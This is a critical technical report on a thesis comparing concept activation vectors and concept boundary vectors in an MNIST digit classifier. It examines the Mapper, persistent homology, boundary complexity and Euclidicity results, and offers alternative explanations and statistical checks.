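Walker compared the digit network's 90 CAVs with its 90 CBVs using cosine similarities between vectors, persistent homology, and Mapper, an algorithm that summarises a set of points as a graph. With each method, he found more pronounced structure among the CBVs. *Concept Boundary Vectors* shows most of these results as plots without stating the values, but it lists the clusters that Mapper found. The counts and calculations below that use this list are original to this report, as are the numerical examples.

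### Vectors that point to 0

Nine vectors in each set have the target 0, one for each of the other digits. *Concept Boundary Vectors* reports that the cosine similarities among these nine vary more for CBVs than for CAVs. The CBVs for 0_6 and 0_7 are dissimilar, while those for 0_7 and 0_9 are similar. Walker suggests that turning a 6 into a 0 takes very different changes from turning a 7 into a 0, whereas a 7 and a 9 need similar changes. He concludes that CBVs seem to capture more of the meaning of these relationships than CAVs do.

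His reading is plausible, and simple geometry shows what it amounts to. Suppose each vector joins two representative points, one for each digit. The similarity between 0_7 and 0_9 is then the cosine of the corner at 0 in the triangle formed by 0, 7 and 9:

cosine = (d₀₇² + d₀₉² − d₇₉²) / (2 · d₀₇ · d₀₉),

where d₀₇ is the distance between the points for 0 and 7, and so on. If 7 and 9 are each 1 unit from 0 but only 0.5 units from each other, the cosine is 0.88. If 6 and 7 are also 1 unit from 0 but 1.3 units from each other, it is 0.16. Evenly spaced digits would always give 0.5. More varied similarities therefore mean that some digits are closer together than others, which is what one would expect if the network places similar-looking digits near each other.

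The CAVs could come from the same uneven arrangement and still show less variation. If random starting weights tilt each CAV so far that two CAVs for the same pair of digits have a similarity of only 0.5, every other similarity also falls by roughly half. Similarities of 0.88 and 0.16 would become 0.44 and 0.08, shrinking the gap from 0.72 to 0.36. Walker's plot can't show whether the CAVs vary less for this reason or because they miss the relationships between digits.

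### Longer-lasting loops

Walker next applied persistent homology to each set, using the angle between two vectors as the distance between them. He reports that the CBVs have more distinct topological features than the CAVs and that their loops persist for longer. He explains the loops as chains of similar vectors that connect.

The previous section showed that such loops appear even when no two digits resemble each other, so the question is why they last longer for CBVs than for CAVs.

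Noise in the CAVs would again produce a difference in the direction Walker found. When repeated CAVs have a similarity of 0.5, the baseline loops last 14.5 degrees instead of 30. Without the births and deaths of the loops in both sets, we can't tell whether the CBVs' loops last longer than the baseline's or the CAVs' loops are just shorter.

### How Mapper builds a graph

Persistent homology shows how long loops last but not which vectors form them. Walker used Mapper to find groups of related vectors. The algorithm has four steps:

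1. Give each point one or more numbers, using a function called the lens.
2. Cover the range of the lens with overlapping intervals. With two or more numbers per point, use overlapping squares, cubes or hypercubes.
3. Within each interval, cluster the points that fall into it.
4. Draw a node for each cluster, and connect two nodes if their clusters have a point in common.

For example, suppose the data points are the twelve hour marks on a clock face with a radius of 1, and the lens is a mark's height above or below the centre. The intervals −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 cover all the heights. The marks from 4 to 8 fall in the bottom interval and form one cluster. The middle interval contains two clusters, with 2, 3 and 4 on the right and 8, 9 and 10 on the left. The marks from 10 round to 2 form one cluster in the top interval. The right cluster shares the 2 with the top cluster and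 the 4 with the bottom one, and the left cluster shares the 10 with the top cluster and the 8 with the bottom one. The graph is therefore a loop of four nodes, which captures the circular shape of the clock face.

The loop appears only at suitable settings. With a single interval, the graph would be one node, and with twenty narrow intervals that barely overlap, each mark would end up alone.

Researchers usually apply Mapper to much larger sets of points. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2021) used it in *TopoAct* to explore the activations of image classifiers, where each point comes from an image. They found branches where classes such as deer and horses separate. Walker's points are the 90 vectors, so a cluster is a group of similar changes from one digit to another.

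He used a program called Kepler Mapper. According to scikit-tda's *kmapper.KeplerMapper*, its default lens adds up each point's entries and rescales the sums to run from 0 to 1. The default clustering method is DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough neighbours within a set distance and leaves out isolated ones. Users can change these settings. *Concept Boundary Vectors* states the number of cubes but not the lens, the overlap or the clustering method.

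### Fewer cubes and tighter clusters

*Concept Boundary Vectors* reports that the CBVs' structure appears in the Mapper graphs with fewer cubes, meaning at a coarser resolution, than the CAVs' structure does. Walker takes this as a sign that the CBVs' structure may be more distinct. The paper also reports that the vectors within a CBV cluster have a higher average cosine similarity than those within a CAV cluster.

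There is some reason to trust coarse structure more. In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) ran Mapper on points from a rolled-up sheet with a hole in it. The graph had one loop at resolutions of 8 and 15 but eleven at 25, because a very fine cover creates loops that are not in the data.

But using the same number of cubes doesn't put the two sets on a common scale. If Walker used the default rescaling, the program stretched each set's lens values to the same range. The cubes could then be wider for one set than for the other, and a single outlying vector could change the width of every cube in its set. "Eleven cubes" is also ambiguous, because scikit-tda's *Source code for kmapper.cover* defines the setting as the number of cubes along each dimension of the lens. A one-dimensional lens would have 11 intervals, with about eight vectors in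 each on average, but a two-dimensional lens would have 121 squares, more than the number of vectors.

The higher similarity within CBV clusters is consistent with the CAVs being noisier. It may also reflect cluster size, because CAVs formed more clusters of three. In the evenly spaced baseline, two vectors with the same target have a similarity of 0.5, but a chain of three, such as 4_5, 4_3 and 9_3, averages only 0.33 because its two ends share no digit and are at right angles.

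### Which vectors cluster together?

The paper lists the clusters at 11 cubes, leaving out duplicates. They break down as follows:

| | CAVs | CBVs |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 19 | 21 |
| Clusters of two vectors | 12 | 19 |
| Of these, both vectors share a target or a source | 12 | 19 |
| Clusters of three vectors | 7 | 2 |
| Of these, all three share one target or one source | 3 | 1 |
| Different vectors in the clusters | 34 of 90 | 35 of 90 |

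All members share a target or a source in 20 of the 21 CBV clusters and 15 of the 19 CAV clusters. For example, the members of the CBV cluster (0_7, 0_9) share a target, and those of the CBV cluster (5_1, 6_1) share a source.

The CBV exception is (4_3, 4_5, 9_3). 4_3 shares its target with 4_5 and its source with 9_3, but 4_5 and 9_3 share neither a target nor a source. Three of the four CAV exceptions, including (4_6, 7_0, 7_6), have the same form. In the fourth, (3_6, 5_6, 9_4), 9_4 has no digit in common with either of the other vectors.

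Walker writes that both lists fit his expectation that vectors cluster when they represent similar changes, and that one could "qualitatively argue" that the CBV clusters are more coherent. Vectors clustered together in these lists share a target or a source far more often than randomly chosen pairs, of which only 18% do. But this is weak evidence for either claim, because in the evenly spaced baseline each vector's nearest neighbours are exactly those that share its target or source. Almost any method that groups the closest vectors would therefore produce clusters like these, even if no digit looked like any other.

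The baseline also explains the linked triples, since a method that joins neighbours to neighbours can link one vector to a second with the same target, and the second to a third with the same source. It doesn't explain why 9_4 joined 3_6 and 5_6. Noise could have moved 9_4 towards one of them. The software could also have caused the grouping. If the user supplies only the lens, it clusters the lens values instead of the original vectors, which can put unrelated vectors together. This is less likely here, because it would probably have mixed up many of the two-member clusters too, unless the lens kept similar vectors close.

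The difference between 20 of 21 and 15 of 19 is also small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, meaning that a split of the exceptions at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the test treats the clusters as independent and many of them overlap.

The listed clusters don't confirm the loops either. Connecting every two clusters that share a vector gives 12 separate pieces for the CAVs and 13 for the CBVs, none of which contains a loop. (This count includes a connection between (4_1, 7_1) and (3_1, 7_1) that the published list omits, although both contain 7_1.) At this resolution, Mapper mostly shows small fragments.

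### Which digits do the clusters treat as alike?

The evenly spaced baseline predicts that vectors in a cluster will share a digit, but not which of the 720 pairs that share a digit will cluster. The pairs that do cluster can therefore contain information about the digits. For example, the cluster (0_7, 0_9) suggests that the network places 7 and 9 close together compared with their distance from 0.

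To see whether there is a pattern, one can take every sharing pair of vectors within a cluster, count it once, and note the two digits that differ. The CAV clusters contain 24 such pairs and the CBV clusters contain 23. Four combinations of digits are the most common overall:

| Digits that differ | CAV pairs | CBV pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 and 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 and 9 | 2 | 3 |
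| The other 41 combinations | 11 | 12 |

These four combinations account for 24 of the 47 pairs. If each pair's digits were random, the four most common would typically account for only about 12. The clusters therefore seem to reflect visual similarity, since a handwritten 4 can look a lot like a 9, and a 3 like a 5.

This is the best evidence in the list that concept vectors capture something about the digits, but it applies to both kinds of vector. The four combinations make up 13 of the 24 CAV pairs and 11 of the 23 CBV pairs. Both kinds of vector come from the same activations, so if the network places 4s near 9s, either method can detect that.

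### Clusters without a mirror image

Mapper's settings also seem to have influenced which clusters appeared. If swapping target and source exactly reverses a vector, then 3_8 and 5_8 are as similar to each other as 8_3 and 8_5 are. But (8_3, 8_5) is a cluster in both lists, and (3_8, 5_8) is in neither.

Among the CBV clusters, only (1_5, 1_6) and (5_1, 6_1) are mirror images of each other, and the CAVs have no mirror-image clusters. With the default lens, every cluster should have a mirror image, because reversing a vector changes the sign of the sum of its entries. This moves the vector to the matching position at the other end of the range, where evenly spaced intervals would group it with the reverses of its original partners.

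Either the lens treated opposite vectors differently, or the vectors weren't exact opposites. Randomness in training could be enough to make CAVs inexact opposites, and CBVs would be inexact too if Walker's program contained the error in the printed algorithm. Either way, the list doesn't simply contain the most similar vectors, and the absence of a cluster doesn't show that the network treats two changes as different.

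The counts of shared targets and shared sources support the same conclusion. In 12 CAV clusters all members share a target digit, and in 3 they all share a source digit. For CBVs, the counts are 11 and 9. A symmetric procedure would give equal counts, because reversing the vectors turns shared targets into shared sources.

### One network and one set of vectors

Like Walker's other tests on digits, this comparison seems to use a single trained network. Walker gives no confidence bands for the persistence diagrams, no results for varying Mapper settings other than the number of cubes, and no null model, such as the differences between ten random points. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

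Such checks matter more for Mapper than for most methods. *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) identifies the clustering method and the metric as crucial causes of instability. Sen and colleagues tested three versions of Mapper on 1,797 handwritten digits, each described by 64 numbers. The conventional version and a variant with a fuzzy cover each produced 12 separate pieces and one loop. Ball Mapper, which covers the points with balls instead of using a lens, produced a single piece with 11,054 loops. Walker had only 90 points, also in 64 dimensions.

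Sen and colleagues used persistent homology to recompute the loops on 20 random subsamples. For a noisy circle, they found the expected single loop every time. Doing the same with Walker's 90 vectors would be misleading, because leaving out vectors removes loops even when there is no noise. In the evenly spaced baseline, dropping one vector reduces the loops from 71 to 70. Resampling the images and recomputing all 90 vectors each time would be better.

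*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a related check on concept vectors in language models. The researchers split the stories for each of 1,036 concepts into two halves, each with 500 stories for each end of the concept, such as warmth and coldness. They computed a vector from each half and used the similarity between the two vectors to estimate the noise. In all three models they tested, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. The relationships between concepts were also largely the same across the models.

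Walker's images would allow the same test, with about 3,000 images of each digit in each half. Training the CAVs should also start from different random weights for each half. Sampling noise may be small with so many images, since *α-TCAV* suggests that the 1/N rule from Wenkmann and Garreau holds for most realistic ways of computing CAVs.

### Is a more distinct shape more faithful?

Walker concludes that CBVs better represent how the network's concepts are entangled. The topological results alone don't show this, because longer-lasting loops can come from vectors that contain less information about the digits. In the earlier example, placing 7 and 9 closer together than the other digits reduced one loop's lifetime from 30 degrees to 8, so vectors that captured this similarity would have the shorter-lasting loop.

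Loops can still be useful in other settings. Athreya and Rosen left them out of their own analysis of activations, but they cite recent work that used loops to diagnose the internal representations of large language models. For differences between classes, however, the lifetimes of loops have to be compared with the lifetimes of loops that the subtraction itself produces.

The results fit a simpler explanation, that CAVs and CBVs reflect the same arrangement of digits but CAVs are noisier. Noise would make the CAVs' similarities less varied, their loops shorter and their clusters looser, as Walker found in all three comparisons. If this is right, CBVs still have a practical advantage over a single CAV, but it may have little to do with the boundary between concepts.

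Averaging many CAVs for each pair of digits would help test this explanation. So would including the difference of means, which has no training noise and doesn't single out the activations near the boundary. If the difference-of-means vectors had loops that lasted as long as the CBVs' and similarities that varied as much, we would not need the boundary to explain Walker's results.

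## Does the shape of the activations explain when either vector works?

In the previous two sections, the points were the 90 concept vectors. Walker also applied topological methods to the activations, where each point is the activation of one digit image in the digit network's 64-dimensional layer. He wanted to check the two assumptions behind every concept vector, linear separability (A1) and homogeneity (A2), and to see whether the vectors influence the logits more where these assumptions hold better. *Concept Boundary Vectors* reports that they generally do.

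The worked examples and significance thresholds below are original calculations.

### Boundary complexity

To check A1, Walker measured how complicated the boundary between each pair of digits is. The method comes from Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, who wanted to match ready-made classifiers to new datasets. Ordinary persistent homology ignores labels, but their version uses them to build a shape that follows the boundary:

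1. Join two points with different labels if they are close enough together.
2. Join two points with the same label if they have a neighbour with the other label in common.
3. Fill in each triangle once it has all three edges, and do the same in higher dimensions.

In the plain version, "close enough" means within a distance ε. This works badly if some parts of the boundary have denser data than others. Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore also define a locally scaled version, which joins points i and j if

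distance ≤ κ · √(ρ_i · ρ_j),

where ρ_i is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour with the other label. The scale is now κ, which has no units. They tested both versions on two-dimensional data whose boundary consists of 25 circles in five sizes. The plain version found the circles in five batches, at five different scales, while the locally scaled version found them all at about the same scale.

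Their three measures of complexity are the total lifetime of H0, the total lifetime of H1, and the sum of the two. Walker adopted the first, which they calculate by adding up the number of connected pieces at each value of κ. They leave out single-point pieces because a boundary needs points from both classes.

For the raw MNIST images, the H0 total is lowest for the digits 0 and 1 (153) and highest for 4 and 9 (1,682), followed by 3 and 5 (1,292) and 7 and 9 (1,283). The three pairs with the highest totals were also among the four most common combinations in Walker's Mapper clusters, so complexity seems to be highest for digits that look alike.

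### Why the ordinary total is the length of a tree

Without labels, the total lifetime of H0 (excluding the last piece, which never dies) is the total length of a minimum spanning tree. Each piece is born at scale zero, so its lifetime is the length of the edge that first joins it to another. As Athreya and Rosen note, pieces die when clusters merge in single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The edges that cause these merges form the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points.

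For the six toy photographs, the tree has two edges of length 1.41 among the plain photographs, two of length 2.24 among the striped ones and one of length 2.83 across the gap. The total length is 10.1, and the edge across the gap makes up less than a third of it.

The total length also depends on the number of points and on scale, since doubling every distance doubles the total. If n points evenly fill a k-dimensional region, the length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/k), so in ten dimensions twice as many points make the tree about 87% longer. A flat boundary with many images could therefore have a higher total than a winding one with few.

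### Does the labelled version escape this?

Local scaling removes the dependence on distance. If all distances double, so does every ρ, and the same points join at the same κ. In the toy example with k = 1, the photographs join as follows:

| Photograph | ρ | κ at which it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Striped (4, 3) | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Plain (2, 1) | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Plain (1, 2) | 3.16 | 1.06 |
| Plain (0, 3) | 4.00 | 1.19 |
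| Striped (5, 5) | 5.00 | 1.20 |
| Striped (6, 2) | 4.12 | 1.21 |

Only one piece contains more than one photograph, and it lasts from κ = 1 onwards. Its contribution to the total doesn't depend on how spread out the photographs are. But local scaling also makes photographs on the far sides of the clouds join almost as early as those at the gap, so the result doesn't describe only the boundary.

The number of points can still matter because sparse samples can split one continuous boundary into several pieces, and more images can either join these pieces or add small new ones. If Ramamurthy and colleagues used 100 values of κ for MNIST, as they did in a two-dimensional example, the boundary between 4 and 9 had about 17 pieces on average. It is hard to tell how many of these are separate in the actual boundary. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) warns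 that such constructions may need very large samples to recover a boundary's topology robustly.

Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that a related construction recovers the boundary from enough samples, but they assume that both classes have data arbitrarily close to every point on the boundary. Classes with a gap between them violate this assumption, so the proof wouldn't cover well-separated digits.

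Walker used their published code with the locally scaled version, k = 3 and 100 values of κ between 0.1 and 2. He describes his measure as the sum of H0 lifetimes but doesn't say whether it leaves out single points. If it includes them, the spanning-tree argument applies again, with κ in place of distance. In the toy example, the total would be 1.00 + 1.06 + 1.19 + 1.20 + 1.21 = 5.66. Each extra photograph would typically add about 1, so the measure would depend heavily on the number of images. MNIST has similar numbers of images for each of the ten digits, which only reduces the problem.

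Even a perfect count of the pieces wouldn't measure linear separability. If one class forms a disc and the other a ring around it, the boundary is a single circle, so H0 is as simple as possible, yet no straight line separates the classes. A probe's accuracy on new images tests A1 more directly.

### Influence falls as complexity rises

Walker compared boundary complexity with logit influence, the average rate at which the target's logit changes along a concept vector. He divided the influences for each target digit by the largest value for that target. Influence was lower where complexity was higher. This correlation was significant at the 5% level for both CAVs and CBVs, and more significant for CBVs. Walker expected this difference because a CBV directly uses the geometry of the boundary.

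The text doesn't give the size of the correlations. With 90 independent vectors, a correlation of −0.21 would be enough for significance at this level but would explain only about 4% of the variation in influence. The 90 vectors also cover only 45 boundaries, because pairs such as 0_6 and 6_0 share the same one. With 45 independent observations, the threshold would be −0.29.

Training noise in the CAVs could again explain why the result is stronger for CBVs. Such noise would weaken the correlation between the CAVs' influence and anything else, including complexity, so CAVs could depend on the boundary as much as CBVs do.

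### Similar digits could explain both

A more serious problem is that similarity between two digits could make the boundary between them more complex and also reduce the influence of even an ideal vector.

Suppose the recorded activations feed directly into the output layer, and each digit's output weights have length 1. Let c be the cosine similarity between the target's weights and the source's. The unit vector that increases the target's lead fastest points along the difference between these weights, and its influence on the target's logit is

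√((1 − c) / 2).

If the weights for the ten digits are evenly spaced, c is −1/9 and the influence is 0.75. If two digits are so similar that c is 0.5, the influence is 0.50. The vector is still the best possible for increasing the target's lead over the source, but its influence is lower because the target and source logits depend on many of the same features.

The correlation therefore doesn't show that a complicated boundary makes a concept vector less accurate. A better test would measure each vector's effect on the lead as a share of the maximum. If this share also fell as boundary complexity rose, the evidence for this explanation would be stronger.

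The same problem affects the original use of these measures. In an example from Ramamurthy and colleagues, a classifier trained on 0 and 9 got 96% accuracy on images of 0 and 4, while one trained on 0 and 5 got 63%. The H0 and H1 totals add up to 479 for 0 and 4, 525 for 0 and 9, and 1,058 for 0 and 5, so the boundary between 0 and 9 matches the boundary between 0 and 4 more closely. But a 4 also looks more like a 9 than like a 5, which could explain the accuracies without topology.

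### How TARDIS scores a point

To check A2, Walker used TARDIS, a method that von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022) introduced in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*. (Rieck also supervised Walker's project.) It gives each point a score called Euclidicity, which despite its name is low where the data look like ordinary flat space and high where they don't. The calculation has five steps:

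1. Choose an inner and an outer radius, and collect the data points whose distance from the chosen point lies between them. They form a ring-shaped region, called an annulus.
2. Estimate the local dimension n of the data. On a line, the annulus consists of two separate pieces. On a flat sheet it is a ring, and in three dimensions it is a hollow shell.
3. Draw the same number of random points from an annulus with the same radii in flat n-dimensional space.
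4. Apply persistent homology to both sets and measure the distance between their persistence diagrams. This is the bottleneck distance, the largest shift that the best matching of their features requires.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of radii and average the distances.

For example, where two lines cross, a small annulus around the crossing contains four pieces of line instead of two, so the crossing gets a high score. Such points are called singularities.

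The result depends on the dimension estimate. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck warn that with a wrong estimate, the method compares the data with a flat space of the wrong dimension. High dimensions also require many points. An n-dimensional annulus needs at least 2n points to form its hole, which is four in two dimensions and 20 in ten. The method uses 50 neighbours and 20 steps for the radii by default, and von Rohrscheidt and Rieck note that data with a high intrinsic dimension may need more neighbours. Walker used 40 neighbours and 5 steps, with a maximum dimension of 10. If the digits' activations vary in close to ten directions, 40 neighbours are very few.

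Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck also applied the method to raw MNIST images, assuming ten dimensions. Images of 1 tended to have low scores, while images of 5 had both high and low ones. On a scale with a maximum of 1, scores averaged 0.39 for images that a simple classifier got wrong and 0.33 for those it got right. This modest but statistically significant difference suggests that the score is related to how hard an image is to classify.

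### Regular interiors and irregular edges

Walker found that Euclidicity was fairly uniform inside each digit's cloud of activations and higher at its boundary. He then compared logit influence with three differences in average Euclidicity:

- the difference between the interior and the boundary of the target's cloud
- the difference between the interiors of the target's and the source's clouds
- the difference between the boundaries of the target's and the source's clouds

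Influence was generally higher where these differences were small, and most of the associations were significant. The most significant ones involved the interiors of the two clouds. Walker concludes that concept vectors work best when the representations of the two concepts are "aligned", meaning that their interiors are similarly regular, not that the clouds point in the same direction.

He also doesn't say whether he used absolute or signed differences. If they were signed, a correlation would mean that influence depends on which digit has the more regular interior, rather than on how similar the two interiors are.

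Any cloud of activations with an edge would have high scores there, even if its concept were perfectly uniform. If activations evenly fill a disc, for example, the annulus around a point in the middle is a complete ring. The annulus around a point on the edge is only about half a ring and has no loop, so it doesn't match the annulus from flat two-dimensional space.

Sparse data can raise the score too. The bottleneck distance has the same units as the activations, and the method chooses its radii from the distances to nearby points. If the points in one region have the same arrangement as those in another but are twice as far apart, their scores are twice as high. Point clouds are often sparser towards the edge, so part of the difference Walker found could come from density.

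Euclidicity also can't confirm A2, because it measures only a small neighbourhood. In the earlier example with zebras near (4, 0) and tigers near (0, 4), most photographs could have low scores because each cluster is regular on its own, even though a single direction poorly describes the step from plain to striped. Activations arranged in a large circle would also get low scores, because a short piece of a circle is nearly straight.

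### Why build a vector from the least regular points?

CBVs had more influence than CAVs, and a CBV uses activations at the boundary, where Euclidicity is highest. This seems strange if homogeneity helps concept vectors.

But the direction across the gap can be clear even when the activations at the edge have high Euclidicity. Suppose two clouds fill two squares whose flat, parallel sides face each other. The activations along these sides have irregular neighbourhoods, because their own cloud lies on only one side of them. With dense enough samples, the boundary normal vectors would still all point almost straight across the gap, so the CBV would describe the step very well.

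The puzzle also applies to CAVs, which come to depend mainly on activations near the boundary if trained long enough. The difference of means would be a useful comparison because it gives every activation equal weight. If irregular activations harmed concept vectors, the difference of means should do better than a CBV for pairs of digits with particularly irregular boundaries.

The interiors produced the most significant associations, which is also odd because a CBV uses interior activations only to decide which pairs to keep. This may be because the interior scores partly identify the digits. If images of 1 have unusually low scores in activation space too, any other property that sets 1 apart would be associated with Euclidicity.

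### Ninety vectors from ten digits

The usual significance tests assume independent observations, but the 90 vectors share digits. Each digit is the target or source of 18 of them, so one unusual digit can affect a fifth of the data.

The problem is worst for the comparison between a target's interior and its own boundary. If Walker used one average for each digit's boundary, as his plot of the averages suggests, this difference is the same for all nine vectors with the same target, so there are only ten different values. With ten independent observations, a correlation must be at least 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.21 for 90. All three comparisons would use only 20 averages, one for the interior and one for the boundary of each digit.

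A permutation test would better account for the shared digits. For boundary complexity, one would randomly reassign the ten digit names in the table of complexities, keeping each row and column together, and recalculate the correlation with influence. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of random correlations at least as strong as the real one. The same test works for Euclidicity if each digit keeps its interior and boundary averages together.

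A small p-value would show that the association is unlikely to come from a chance assignment of scores to digits in this network. It wouldn't show that irregular activations make concept vectors work less well, because similarity between digits could affect both. Comparing the same pair of digits across many networks would help rule this out. If 4_9 had more influence in networks with a simpler boundary between 4 and 9, the digits' appearance couldn't explain the difference, because the images would be the same for every network.

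### Other studies of activations

Three other topological studies of image classifiers examined how classes separate inside a network, but none tested whether the shape of the activations predicts how well a concept vector works.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore and colleagues report that meaningful distinctions among images correlate with topological separations between classes in their Mapper graphs. Their system is mainly a tool for exploring a network and forming hypotheses. For each image, it uses the activation at one randomly chosen position in a convolutional layer, and that position may correspond to the object or its background.

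Purvine and colleagues extended this approach by choosing positions in different ways, using 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. With random positions, the classes formed clear branches in layer 16, the last convolutional layer. With positions that mostly covered the foreground, notable branches appeared by layer 15. Positions that covered the background also separated the classes in both layers. This fits the earlier evidence that concept vectors can pick up a horse's pasture as well as the horse.

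They also measured the purity of each Mapper node as 1 divided by the number of classes in it, and found that purity increased in deeper layers. This measure is crude because a node with 99 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. Their distances between persistence diagrams hardly depended on the training run but failed a test of sensitivity to removing important directions from the activations, so a stable topological summary can miss changes that matter.

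Athreya and Rosen used H0 to follow the classes through a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with 20 test images from each of the ten classes. For each class, they found the cluster with the most of its images. Their homogeneity score, which is unrelated to Euclidicity, is the share of all images that lie in these clusters. It stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11.

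The rise may look more sudden than it is, because the method chooses the distance scale that maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Purity is the share of images that belong to their cluster's majority class. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 1, homogeneity is 0.05 and the total is 0.715. A scale with a purity of 0.6 and a homogeneity of 0.9 would total 0.69, so the method would choose the single-image clusters instead and give a homogeneity of 0.05.

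A1 also doesn't require clusters in H0. In Walker's similar transformer, classifiers could distinguish the categories fairly accurately by layer 6, well before the layers where Athreya and Rosen found clear clusters, though he doesn't say whether these classifiers were linear. Classes can be linearly separable without forming clusters. For example, the activations of two classes could form two long, parallel rows. If neighbours within each row are further apart than the rows are from each other, single-linkage clustering joins points across the gap first, even though a straight line separates the rows.
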